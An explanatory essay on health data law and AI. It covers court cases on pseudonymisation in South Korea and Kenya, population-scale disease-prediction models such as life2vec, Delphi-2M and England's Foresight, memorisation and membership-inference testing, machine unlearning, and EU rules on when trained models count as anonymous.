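South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act lets companies use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archives in the public interest. It also gives people the right to have processing of their data suspended. Five customers of the mobile operator SK Telecom relied on that right to ask the company to stop pseudonymising their data. The company refused, arguing that the right is limited for pseudonymised information, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules "SKT to Stop Pseudonymizing Personal Data," Subscribers Win Lawsuit*. The customers sued in early 2021 and won at first instance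 in January 2023.

They argued that customers could object while their data were being coded. The exemption covers data that a company has already coded, but during the coding the data still identify the customer. The industry took the threat seriously. *Telecom Companies Facing a Data Lifeline Crisis*, an Asia Business Daily editorial published while the case was pending at the Supreme Court, warned that phone companies faced tight limits on the data they hoped to use for AI.

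In July 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled against the customers, holding that pseudonymisation is not the kind of "processing" that people can stop. According to *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI* (Lee, 2025), the court called pseudonymisation a legitimate way to protect data because it lowers the risk of identification, and said it plays a key role in promoting data use as the country develops AI.

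Open Net (2025), a Korean digital rights group, called the decision "simply illogical". The act's definition of processing includes editing, storing, searching and using data, and replacing a name with a code seems to fall under at least one of these. In England, the Information Commissioner had concluded more than twenty years earlier, after the Source Informatics case, that anonymising data does count as processing.

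The court's position makes some sense, because coding reduces the danger to customers and it would be strange if people could insist that a company keep their data in identifiable form. But the five customers wanted to prevent the uses that coding makes lawful, not to keep their data identifiable. After the ruling, they cannot object before the coding, because it does not count as processing, or after it, because the act limits the right to stop the processing of coded data. They therefore have no opportunity to object, even though nobody has decided that the value of research outweighs their objections. Taiwan's Constitutional Court, by contrast, treated coding and the right to stop as separate safeguards and required both.

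In *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*, Min describes pseudonymisation in South Korea as a legal condition that allows the use of data without consent. The country's privacy regulator issued revised guidelines on pseudonymisation on 31 March 2026. The Supreme Court case concerned phone customers, and a later court could treat medical records more strictly because they are more sensitive. However, the act also covers health data, and the definition of processing is the same for every type of record.

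### Kenya's agreement with the United States

On 4 December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health agreement and a separate data-sharing agreement. The United States committed $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million, largely to prevent and treat HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (2025) argues that the health agreement's extensive data-sharing duties raise questions about privacy, consent and accountability. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) notes that people were debating the risks before the government published the text.

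The Consumer Federation of Kenya and the senator Okiya Omtatah each went to court. Their cases led to several orders in a year. All but the last were interim, applying only until a court decided the main case.

| Date | Court | What it ordered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | High Court | The government must not share health data under the deal, but could carry out the rest | Interim |
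| 19 December 2025 | High Court | The government must not carry out any of the framework | Interim, with no finding on its legality |
| 12 May 2026, with reasons in October | Court of Appeal | Lifted the order of 19 December | Interim, pending the government's appeal |
| 8 December 2026 | High Court | Declared both agreements void | Judgment on the main case, open to appeal |

*Why court has barred US-Kenya Sh207 billion deal* (Muthoni, 2025) reported that the first and narrowest order, by Justice Bahati Mwamuye, blocked only the transfer of Kenyans' health information. Eight days later, Justice E. C. Mwita suspended the whole framework in *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs* (2025). Omtatah had argued that medical data are private and that the state can share them only with the patient's permission. The government replied that the framework was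 not binding, that nobody had begun to carry it out, and that its terms required officials to follow Kenyan law. Mwita did not rule on these arguments, but held that the questions were serious and that a later judgment would be "merely academic" if the violation had already happened, because it could not be reversed.

The Court of Appeal also relied on irreversible harm, but it considered the harm of blocking the agreement. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the government told the judges that doing so threatened health programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans. The judges concluded that some patients might die if treatment stopped, and stressed that nobody had yet declared the framework unconstitutional. Mwita's order had suspended both HIV medicine and data sharing, whereas Mwamuye's had kept the two separate. Judging by these rulings, Mwamuye's narrower order was the better way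 to protect privacy because it did not sacrifice patients' treatment.

In November the American envoy Carla Benini defended the agreement by saying that the patient data were anonymised, The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reported. The Consumer Federation's argument went beyond identification. It told the court that once the data had gone abroad, Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall them, or restrict or oversee their use, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). Anonymised data can still train a commercial product or shape a decision about a country's disease risks.

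On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi declared both agreements void. According to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), by the Kenyan health rights organisation KELIN, she did so because the government had made them without the public participation, transparency and accountability that Article 10 of the constitution requires. She accepted the government's view that the framework was not a treaty, but held that it was still binding and that the executive could not commit the people to it without involving them. She refused the government's request to suspend the ruling for 30 days to allow for talks with the United States and with legislators, ABC News reported in *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026).

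On that reasoning, the government had to consult the public before signing, and it could sign a similar agreement again if it did so properly. The judgment does not give individual patients a right to refuse, or settle whether anonymising their records would have been enough. It also came almost seven months after the Court of Appeal had let the programme go ahead, and declaring the agreements void cannot by itself retrieve any records that Kenya sent in the meantime.

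## 2023 to 2026: training models on whole populations

Researchers can now train a model on the dated records of millions of people to estimate which illnesses each person is likely to get next. In a 2025 test on hospital records, such a model did not reliably reveal whether a given patient had been in the training data, but it sometimes produced sensitive diagnoses when the tester already knew a lot about the patient. Opting out before training keeps a patient's records out of the training data. Once the model is trained, only full retraining reliably removes a record's influence, and a registry cannot retrain copies it no longer controls.

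### One patient as a sequence

The record of Margaret Ellis, the invented patient, now also includes two prescriptions. Software replaces each entry with a token, a symbol from a fixed list, and sorts the tokens by date.

| Date | Entry | Token | Days since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Woman born in 1974 | FEMALE, BORN_1974 | |
| 12 June 2011 | Birth of triplets | DX_TRIPLETS | |
| 4 September 2016 | Left leg amputated | DX_LEG_AMPUTATION | 1,911 |
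| 4 October 2016 | Gabapentin, for nerve pain | RX_GABAPENTIN | 30 |
| 9 February 2021 | Alcohol dependence | DX_ALCOHOL | 1,589 |
| 23 February 2021 | Acamprosate, to help her stay off alcohol | RX_ACAMPROSATE | 14 |

At each point in the sequence, the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. The software then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of that token. Suppose alcohol dependence came after the gabapentin and the model had given it a probability of 0.02. The loss is then about 3.9. The software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable, and if the probability rises to 0.10, the loss falls to 2.3.

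Training repeats this for every event in every patient's record and looks for the weights that give the smallest total:

minimise Σ −log p(next event | earlier events)

The model can lower the loss on Ellis's 2021 diagnosis in two ways. It can learn a pattern that holds across thousands of patients, for example that people in long-term pain after an amputation are more likely to drink heavily. It can also learn that triplets followed by an amputation lead to alcohol dependence, which is true of exactly one patient. The formula does not distinguish between the two, so developers keep some patients' records out of training and compare the loss on those records with the loss on the training data. If the loss is much lower on the training data, the model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned details that don't apply to anyone else.

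### life2vec and the Danish registers

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, trained a model called life2vec on Denmark's national registers. They combined hospital diagnoses with jobs, income and place of residence from 2008 to 2015 for 3,252,086 residents aged 25 to 65. They trained the model on data from a random 70% of these people, about 2.28 million, and used 15% to choose settings and 15% for testing.

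The researchers trained life2vec to fill in hidden tokens from the rest of a person's tokens and to recognise whether events were in the right order, rather than to predict the next event. They then adapted it to predict whether people up to the age of 55 would survive the four years after 1 January 2016. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41. This was 11% better than the comparison methods, which included life tables and simpler neural networks, but the model is still far from able to predict when an individual will die.

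The researchers also adapted life2vec to predict how 9,794 people had answered four personality questions, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. It scored higher than a simpler network on all four, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. Such reuse makes purpose limitation harder to apply, because a committee that approves a study of early death may also be approving weights that researchers can adapt to predict personality.

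Residents had no say in whether their records were used to train life2vec. Savcisens and colleagues selected people by age, residence and the completeness of their records, and did not exclude anyone for objecting. They explain that research and statistical uses are exempt from parts of the GDPR, including the right to have data erased. To protect residents' data, the researchers worked with pseudonymised records inside Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, which logs all access. The rules forbid anyone to use life2vec for decisions about individuals, or to look for personal data "that may be memorized by the model".

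A study like this may not need a whole country's records. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that beat traditional methods on 18 prediction tasks using data on about 65,000 people from long-running panel studies. If a model can learn that much from people who agreed to take part, it is harder to argue that researchers must use everybody's records, at least for common outcomes, though studying rare diseases still requires data on large numbers of people.

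### Delphi-2M, trained on volunteers and tested on Danes

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) used the next-event method in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained Delphi-2M, a modified version of the early language model GPT-2, on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort of about 500,000 adults who joined between 2006 and 2010. The model's vocabulary covers 1,256 diagnoses and death, and includes only the first occurrence of each diagnosis. The model also takes sex, body mass, smoking and drinking as inputs. It does not use prescriptions, so it would leave out Ellis's gabapentin and acamprosate.

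Delphi-2M predicts when the next event will happen as well as what it will be. For each possible event, the model gives a daily rate. If λ is the rate for the event that actually happened, Λ is the sum of all the rates and T is the number of days until the event, the loss for that step works out as:

−log λ + ΛT

The loss falls if the model assigned a high rate to the event that happened, and rises if it assigned high rates to events during a long period without any. The software also inserts "no event" tokens, on average one every five years, so the model can update its estimates during healthy periods.

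The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who got a disease above one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | People | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Next diagnosis, volunteers left out of training | 100,639 | 0.76 |
| Diagnosis ten years ahead, same volunteers | 100,639 | 0.70 |
| Diagnoses in a later year, UK Biobank | 471,057 | 0.69 |
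| Diagnoses in a later year, Danish residents aged 50 to 80 | 1.93 million | 0.67 |

Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test. In simulations of people's health after the age of 60, it got 17% of diagnoses right in the first year and less than 14% after twenty years, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. These results are much more suitable for planning for a population than for forecasting one person's future.

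The two groups had different rights. The UK Biobank volunteers had given written consent and could withdraw at any time, although Shmatko and colleagues do not explain how a withdrawal would affect a model already trained. The Danish test covered all residents of Denmark in the age range, under data protection law and without individual consent.

However, the model was not trained on the Danish records. The researchers tested the finished model at the registry without changing its weights. Testing poses much less risk to privacy than training, because only performance figures need to leave the registry.

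The drawback is that volunteers are not typical. UK Biobank participants are on average richer, better educated and more often white than the British population, and they all had to survive long enough to join. Delphi-2M reproduced these biases and was also affected by gaps in the data. For example, it predicted septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, at eight times the usual rate in people who had any other hospital record, partly because the cohort's hospital data were incomplete. The best argument for training on a registry of the whole population is that it would avoid the bias from volunteering. Researchers still often use volunteer data. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), for example, analyses a similar model built on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 participants in the same cohort.

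### What stays in the weights

Memorisation of a patient's record is easy to confuse with ordinary medical inference. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A model should suggest tuberculosis if the patient has a cough and is losing weight. If the patient has only high blood pressure and knee pain, but the model suggests tuberculosis because the patient's record was in its training data, it has memorised the record.

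A model's size limits how much of its training data it can retain. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million weights and was trained on data from 402,799 people. That is about five weights per person, which leaves little room to store everyone's history, but the model could still store a few unusual ones.

A related risk is membership inference, an attempt to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. It usually relies on the model being more confident about records it was trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) explains that overfitted models leak the most, and that models trained on one hospital's small group of patients are more exposed than models trained on millions. If a model was trained on an addiction clinic's patients, membership alone would reveal the diagnosis. Membership reveals almost nothing when the model was trained on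 a whole country, because nearly everyone is a member, though a person's absence could hint that they had opted out.

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of American hospital records with names removed. They assumed that an outsider could do no more than type in part of a patient's record and read the output.

In the membership test, which used 10,000 records, the model was slightly more confident about those from its training data, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another test, attempts to read sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal summary of a patient did no better than chance.

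The model's continuation of a patient's record matched the real one more closely when the model was given more of the record. The closest matches were short sequences of routine laboratory tests with normal results, whose disclosure would harm nobody. The model produced rare codes less often than they appeared in the data.

They then looked for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness, after removing every code directly related to the condition from the input. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of the model's continuations contained the sensitive diagnosis. When the model had only the patient's age, they flagged nobody. When it had the first 50 codes of each record, they flagged 162 patients for substance abuse, 58% of them correctly, and 202 for mental illness, 72% of them correctly. The correctly flagged patients were only 8% of those with substance abuse and 11% of those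 with mental illness.

A model can guess a diagnosis correctly without having memorised the patient's record. For one patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another patient was a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department after several falls and went home soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations, though little in the record suggested it. To separate inference from memorisation, the researchers changed a patient's age and ran the model again. In the two cases they show in detail, the prediction stayed much the same at nearby ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

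The last test covered patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. The researchers gave the model a patient's age and the rare code. Two codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, led to worrying results. Both codes already imply the sensitive category, so the model may have inferred it without memorising anyone. But these patients are the easiest to identify, so a leak about them would do the most harm.

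The results are fairly reassuring about the average patient in one model. The membership result is weaker evidence, because a different attack might succeed where this one failed, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites earlier work showing that a standard method substantially underestimates leakage. The tests also did not cover an outsider with direct access to the model's weights.

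Outsiders could not easily repeat these tests on a national registry model, because they would need access to both the model and everyone's records. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose their model partly because its training records were public, so they could check its answers against them. Other researchers used the same records for the same reason in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025). A national registry would have to run the tests itself or admit independent testers to its secure environment. Shmatko and colleagues checked their own model, Delphi-2M, and found that the histories it generated were no more similar to the training data than the records of volunteers left out of training were. Their check covers the typical generated history, but not a determined search for one patient.

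### Can an opt-out reach a finished model?

The surest method is to remove objectors' records before training, so that the model never processes them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls removing data from a training set straightforward. The registry loses some data, however, and must apply objections to every copy that a training team uses. The method also protects only people who object in time, which depends on when the registry tells them and how long it then waits. NHS Digital allowed seven weeks in 2021.

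When people object after training, the registry can remove their records and retrain the model from the start, which has the same effect as if they had objected in time. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) warns that retraining is often prohibitively expensive for large models and repeated requests. That is true of the largest language models, but much less so of models like Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues retrained four times to check that their results held. A health agency that can afford to train a model of that size once can probably afford to retrain it every year. A developer that adapts a big commercial language model can limit the cost by repeating only the training that used patient records.

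Machine unlearning is meant to avoid that cost by changing the finished weights directly. In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on records from an American hospital's critical care units. They adapted two medical language models to predict ten common diagnoses from admission notes, using 30,257 records. They used each method to remove selected records and compared the result with a model retrained without them. The table gives their results for BioLinkBERT, the stronger of the two models, after removing 128 records, half of which resembled records that were kept. Accuracy is the F1 score, which reflects both missed diagnoses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On the membership measure, 0 means that a test could not distinguish removed patients from patients the model had never processed.

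| Version of the model | Accuracy on new patients | Accuracy on removed patients | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Retrained without the records | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent, with practice on remaining records | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial unlearning, protecting important weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
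| Bad Teacher | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the removed records, and used alone, it ruined the model. Bad Teacher trains the model to copy a deliberately poor model on the removed records and a good one on the rest, and the model lost about a fifth of its original accuracy. Sharma and colleagues judge SCRUB the best overall. It alternates between training the model to move away from its old answers on the removed records and training it to keep its old answers on the rest.

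The table supports a less favourable reading of SCRUB. A model that had forgotten the 128 patients should do about as well on them as the retrained model, which scored 0.60. SCRUB scored 0.65, slightly above the original model. These differences are small and could be chance, but they are no evidence of forgetting. The membership score doesn't help either, because it was already close to zero for the original model. Gradient ascent with further training on the remaining records matched the retrained model best on the removed patients, but with the weaker language model its accuracy dropped noticeably once the researchers removed more than 512 records. Most methods got worse as the number of removals grew towards 5% of the training data.

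A registry would need unlearning to work repeatedly. *AMNESIA* (2026), which introduces a test set built from 8,820 patient notes, observes that withdrawn consent, revised diagnoses and corrected records keep producing new data to remove. *High-Dimensional Statistics* concludes that researchers still poorly understand how accurate most unlearning methods are and whether anyone can certify that they worked. Unlearning may reduce a patient's influence on a model, but a registry could not yet promise the patient that this influence had been removed.

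Developers can also limit each person's influence on the model in advance. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* proposes protecting the data before training, so that the model already has a formal privacy guarantee for anyone who opts out later. Differential privacy, an established technique, adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. Too much noise makes the model less accurate, usually most for rare diseases. Limiting influence in advance would also protect people who never hear about the opt-out. However, it does not remove anyone's data, so it would not satisfy a patient who objects to their data being used for training at all.

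### A yearly model and a February opt-out

Suppose a national registry trains a new model every 1 January, and Ellis opts out on 1 February. Future extracts will leave out her record, but the current model, which was trained on it, stays in use until the following January, eleven months later. If hospitals need another three months to test each new version before they switch, the delay is fourteen months.

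If 500,000 people object at a steady pace during the year, the current model will, on average, have been trained on data from 250,000 people who have since objected, and by late December the number will be close to 500,000. Training every three months instead would cut the average to 62,500, but the registry would pay for four training runs a year, and hospitals would have to test four new versions.

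The registry could run an unlearning method on Ellis's record in February, but it would have trouble showing that this had worked. If a membership test cannot detect that the original model was trained on her record, it cannot confirm that unlearning removed the record's influence. If a company took a copy of the weights in March, neither unlearning nor the January retraining would change that copy.

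The delay matters less if the model has retained nothing specific to Ellis. Removing one typical patient's record from training data covering millions barely changes a model's predictions. But Ellis's record is not typical, and she may object to its use regardless of what the weights contain. A registry could truthfully tell patients that opting out keeps their records out of future training and takes effect in the model at the next scheduled version.

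### When a model counts as anonymous

In the EU, what Ellis can demand depends on whether the weights are personal data. The Irish data protection authority asked the EU's privacy regulators about this in September 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) responded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Details of people in the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, even though nobody could find them by reading the weights.

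The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that somebody could extract any training subject's personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must count every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Because the test covers any person in the data, a low average risk is not enough. The membership result from Tonekaboni and colleagues would help a developer who claimed that a model was anonymous, but the developer would still have to account for the risk to patients with rare diagnoses.

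Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, looking at how unusual the training records are, who can use the model and what else those people know. A model available to everyone needs stronger evidence than one that only employees can use. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. The developer must document its work, including the ratio of training data to weights. If a regulator cannot confirm the claim of anonymity, it may find that the developer has breached its legal duty to show compliance.

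If Ellis's registry model is anonymous, data protection law does not apply to it, and her objection affects only future extracts. If it is not anonymous, using it means processing her data, and she can rely on her GDPR rights, subject to research exemptions like those that applied in Denmark. The European Health Data Space has its own rule for data already in use when someone objects.

The EDPB suggests measures that might make training more acceptable. Developers could wait a reasonable time between collecting data and using them, offer an unconditional opt-out before training starts, and let people report that a model has reproduced their data. These suggestions concern developers that rely on their own "legitimate interests" as a legal basis. Public registries usually rely on a statute, and the opinion does not analyse the GDPR's special rules on health data or on using data for a new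 purpose. Its sections on anonymity and unlawful training are therefore the most relevant to registries.

The standard may change, because the opinion refers regulators to 2014 guidance on anonymising data that the draft guidelines the EDPB adopted in July 2026 would replace. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) stresses that, under the draft, anonymity depends on who holds the data. A model could therefore be anonymous for a hospital that only receives its predictions but personal data for the registry, which holds the original records and could compare them with the model's output.

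### If the training was unlawful

The EDPB also said that if a developer had no legal basis for the data it trained on, regulators can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to delete the unlawful part of the data. If that isn't possible, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. They may take into account whether the developer can fix the problem by retraining.

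The effect on later use depends on who uses the model and whether it still holds personal data:

- A developer that keeps using its own model, with personal data still in it, may find that the later use is unlawful too. Regulators decide this on the facts.
- An organisation that acquires such a model from someone else must check how the developer obtained the data. It cannot ignore a court or regulator that has already found a breach.
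- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not make the later use unlawful. A regulator can still take action over the training.

The rule for anonymous models follows from the definition of personal data, but it could reward a developer for breaking the law. Under today's law, a company that had trained an anonymous model on Denmark's illegally collected family doctors' records could have kept using the model after the database was deleted, unless a regulator ordered otherwise. Regulators could remove that incentive by ordering the company to delete the model as a penalty for the training, and the EDPB's list of powers appears to leave room for this.

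The training was lawful when it took place, so Ellis's late opt-out does not make the model a product of unlawful training. If the registry had received her objection in December and trained on her record anyway, its legal basis for using the record would be in doubt.

### Weights and the output check

A secure processing environment depends on checking what leaves it. Minimum group sizes, such as three people in Taiwan or ten in Iceland, work because each cell of a table describes a definite group that staff can count.

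A minimum group size would either allow every weight or be meaningless, because each of Delphi-2M's 2.2 million weights reflects the records of many people at once and none belongs to a countable set of patients. The EDPB explains that models usually do not contain records that someone could isolate or link, but that people may still infer personal information from them.

A checker cannot review every answer a model might give. A table contains a fixed number of results, but people can ask a model endless questions, including very narrow ones such as what usually follows triplets and an amputation. Filters that block sensitive answers do not solve this, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the filters. The EDPB notes that measures added to a model's outputs may do nothing to stop direct extraction, and that any judgement about anonymity must consider direct access to the model.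 Releasing successive versions adds another risk, because someone with two versions could compare them for signs of the people removed in between.

A registry can keep a model's weights inside the secure environment and release only predictions or summary figures. Statistics Denmark's rules for life2vec allow researchers to publish aggregate statistics from the model's predictions, which output checkers can review as usual. The privacy risk also depends on how much detail a model exposes. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), which examines models trained on heart recordings, distinguishes between outsiders who see only a single score and those who can see the model's internal summary of a recording, which gives them more information for inferring whether someone's data was used in training.

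A hospital cannot run a model for its patients if the weights never leave the research centre. One compromise would be to release a model trained on artificial records. Shmatko and colleagues had Delphi-2M generate 400,000 invented health histories and trained a new model on those alone. Its average AUC was 0.74, about 0.03 below the original's. The new model never processed a real record, but any detail that Delphi-2M had memorised could pass into the invented histories. The registry would therefore still have to test them before release.

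A registry can replace a model itself if the weights stay in its own environment. If it lets them leave, it can require recipients by contract to replace each version when a new one is ready and delete the old one, but it would have to rely on them to do so.

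## 2025 to 2026: England's Foresight model

Researchers in London trained a generative model called Foresight on the coded health records of about 57 million people in England, including records that GP practices had supplied for work on COVID-19. NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025, three weeks after its public launch, because family doctors' representatives questioned whether it was lawful. The project has not resumed. No court has ruled on Foresight, so its legal position rests on statements by officials, the data protection regulator and campaigners.

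### From two hospital trusts to the whole country

An earlier version of Foresight was trained on data from patients at two London hospital trusts. *Foresight*, a set of slides by three of the researchers (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025), gives a figure of 1.5 million patients for one of them, King's College Hospital. That version used doctors' notes as well as codes, and the work stayed behind the hospital's firewall. Its forecasts of a patient's next diagnosis reached a precision of 68% and 76% in two sets of hospital data, according to *New AI tool may offer insights into patients' future health* by Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that promotes research on health records.

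The national version uses only coded events. Like Delphi-2M, it learns to predict the next event in a patient's history, but its vocabulary is far larger, with about 40,000 codes for diagnoses, operations, medicines and other events. Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, reported that it uses Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The researchers used its design but, according to the slides, started from random weights, so the model contains nothing Meta's version had learned from text. It has 243 million weights, and training took four days on eight graphics processors.

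The published counts of people and events differ. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives 57 million people and over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The slides give the same number of people but about 8 billion events. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million people and 13 billion events. The team trained several versions, which may explain the differences. By the slides' figures, the model has about four weights per patient, close to Delphi-2M's ratio, so the same limit on memorisation applies.

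The choice of years matters for privacy. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of myocardial infarction, heart failure*, another study from the same research consortium, explains that the records GP practices supplied contain each patient's entire coded history. If Foresight used only events after November 2018, Margaret Ellis's sequence would include her alcohol dependence in 2021 but leave out the triplets and the amputation, by which a former neighbour would recognise her. That would protect her fairly well, but not everybody, because some people have distinctive histories within five years. The campaign group medConfidential gave the example of a woman who has had three or more children, whose dates of maternity care remain in the data and are almost certainly unique to her.

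Researchers could work on the records only inside NHS England's secure data environment. The trained model also stays there, which addresses one worry about trained models, that people will copy the weights and query them outside the registry's control. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, but NHS England states that they never had access to the data or the model. When the model was launched, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued that the richness that makes such data valuable also makes them very hard to anonymise, and that the models should remain under strict NHS control.

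### A COVID-19 project with wider aims

The researchers hoped that one model could replace many narrow ones. Doctors and planners use separate formulas for each question, such as the risk of dying after admission with COVID-19, and these fail on patients unlike those in the original data. A model trained on the whole population could forecast any outcome in its vocabulary, and the data would include enough people with rare diseases and from small ethnic groups to test the model on them. Richard Dobson, who helped lead the work, called the national data "broad but shallow" in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), and hoped to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans.

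None of this would normally justify using the GP records, because practices had supplied them for COVID-19 purposes only. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry on a public register, gives the researchers' case that it served such a purpose. They argued that the pandemic had shown the health service needed to know who was vulnerable, for example to decide whom to vaccinate first. They also said a general model could make predictions quickly in a future pandemic and help answer "what if" questions about the last one. The project's full title limits it to patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic".

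The team planned to test the model on the direct and indirect effects of COVID-19 by predicting the risk of some 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after an infection and during 2023. If any illness in 2023 can count as an indirect effect, the restriction to COVID-19 excludes very little. The pandemic did have indirect effects, however, because people missed appointments and treatments, and a model limited to respiratory illness could not detect the consequences.

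Other stated aims were not specific to the pandemic. The register entry describes "a single model for all diseases in all individuals" and suggests using it to screen for disease or simulate clinical trials. It also expresses hope that the work will exemplify the government's ambition to build British foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. Only one of the three aims listed in the slides is about COVID-19. The others are to show that the NHS can train AI on national data at scale and to stimulate debate about how it should use those data for all patients.

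medConfidential later claimed that the researchers and their supporters had barely mentioned the COVID-19 limit at the launch and stressed it only after doctors complained. The limit was public before then. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported on 8 May that the model was "currently limited to Covid-19 research". NHS England's case study also lists uses beyond COVID-19 among the team's future plans, which implies that everyone understood the present limit. The harder question is whether building a general model, and then testing it only on COVID-19 questions, respects that limit. The weights are the same whatever the researchers ask of them first.

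### Who approved what

The researchers got the GP records through a data sharing agreement between NHS Digital and CVD-COVID-UK, a consortium of universities studying COVID-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK, runs the consortium. NHS Digital had collected the records under directions the health secretary issued in 2020, and had sent practices a notice setting out what to supply. The agreement covered 49 linked datasets, according to medConfidential. Foresight's register entry lists 29 of them, including records of mental health care, talking therapies and maternity care. According to the slides, the model used eight.

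The health minister Gillian Merron told the House of Lords on 30 June 2025 that the agreement let the consortium approve individual projects itself, through an oversight committee that included someone from the national body (Merron, 2025, *Medical Records*). She said the independent groups that advise on data access had reviewed the agreement several times but did not review individual projects.

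| Date | Who was involved | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 and July 2021 | Advisory group of GPs' representatives | The consortium's agreement |
| June 2020 to November 2022, at eight meetings | NHS Digital's independent advisory group | The consortium's agreement |
| December 2023 | The consortium's own approval process | Foresight |
| February 2024 | NHS England's Advisory Group for Data | Notice of a change to the agreement that an official had already approved |

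NHS England defended the project by saying that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the agreement. The group had done so, but its last review was more than two years before Foresight was approved. The arrangement made sense in 2020, when researchers were studying blood clots or vaccines and needed answers within weeks. Nobody was then considering whether a committee should be able to approve a generative model of the whole population.

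medConfidential set out its objections in a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). NHS England's website promised that the GPs' group would examine any application involving GP data, and that its public register would list the uses. The group's minutes contain no discussion of Foresight, and the register contained only the consortium's general entry, which also ruled out "sub-licensing". From this medConfidential inferred that HDR UK had treated the records as its own. Merron's answer weakens that inference, because the agreement did allow the consortium to approve projects. It strengthens the complaint against NHS England, which had signed an agreement that didn't match what it was telling the public.

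### Which opt-outs applied

A Type 1 objection kept a patient's GP records out of Foresight from the start, but it did not block their hospital records. NHS England's case study does not mention whether the researchers entirely excluded people missing from the GP table, as Wood and colleagues had done in their study of strokes.

The National Data Opt-out did not apply to Foresight. medConfidential, a critic of the project, accepted that genuine pandemic work was legitimately exempt, but argued that the exemption depended on the purpose. If Foresight was not really a COVID-19 project, NHS England needed another reason to ignore opt-outs. The researchers could not have honoured them because they did not know who had opted out.

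NHS England's other reason would have been its policy of not applying the opt-out to data it classes as anonymised. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, described the Foresight data as "anonymised" at the launch. But the records linked all of a patient's events under one code, which makes them pseudonymised. The ICO had confirmed in new guidance two months before the launch that pseudonymised data are still personal data. According to medConfidential, NHS England's register still relied on the ICO's 2012 code, written under an earlier data protection act. In April 2025 a peer challenged NHS England's refusal to apply the opt-out to pseudonymised records in a Lords question. Merron, replying for the government in May, called the new guidance "helpful and welcome".

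Patients who had used the national opt-out, which takes a few minutes online, were included in the training data, while those who had sent a form to their GP were partly excluded. Few patients could have predicted this from the names of the two schemes.

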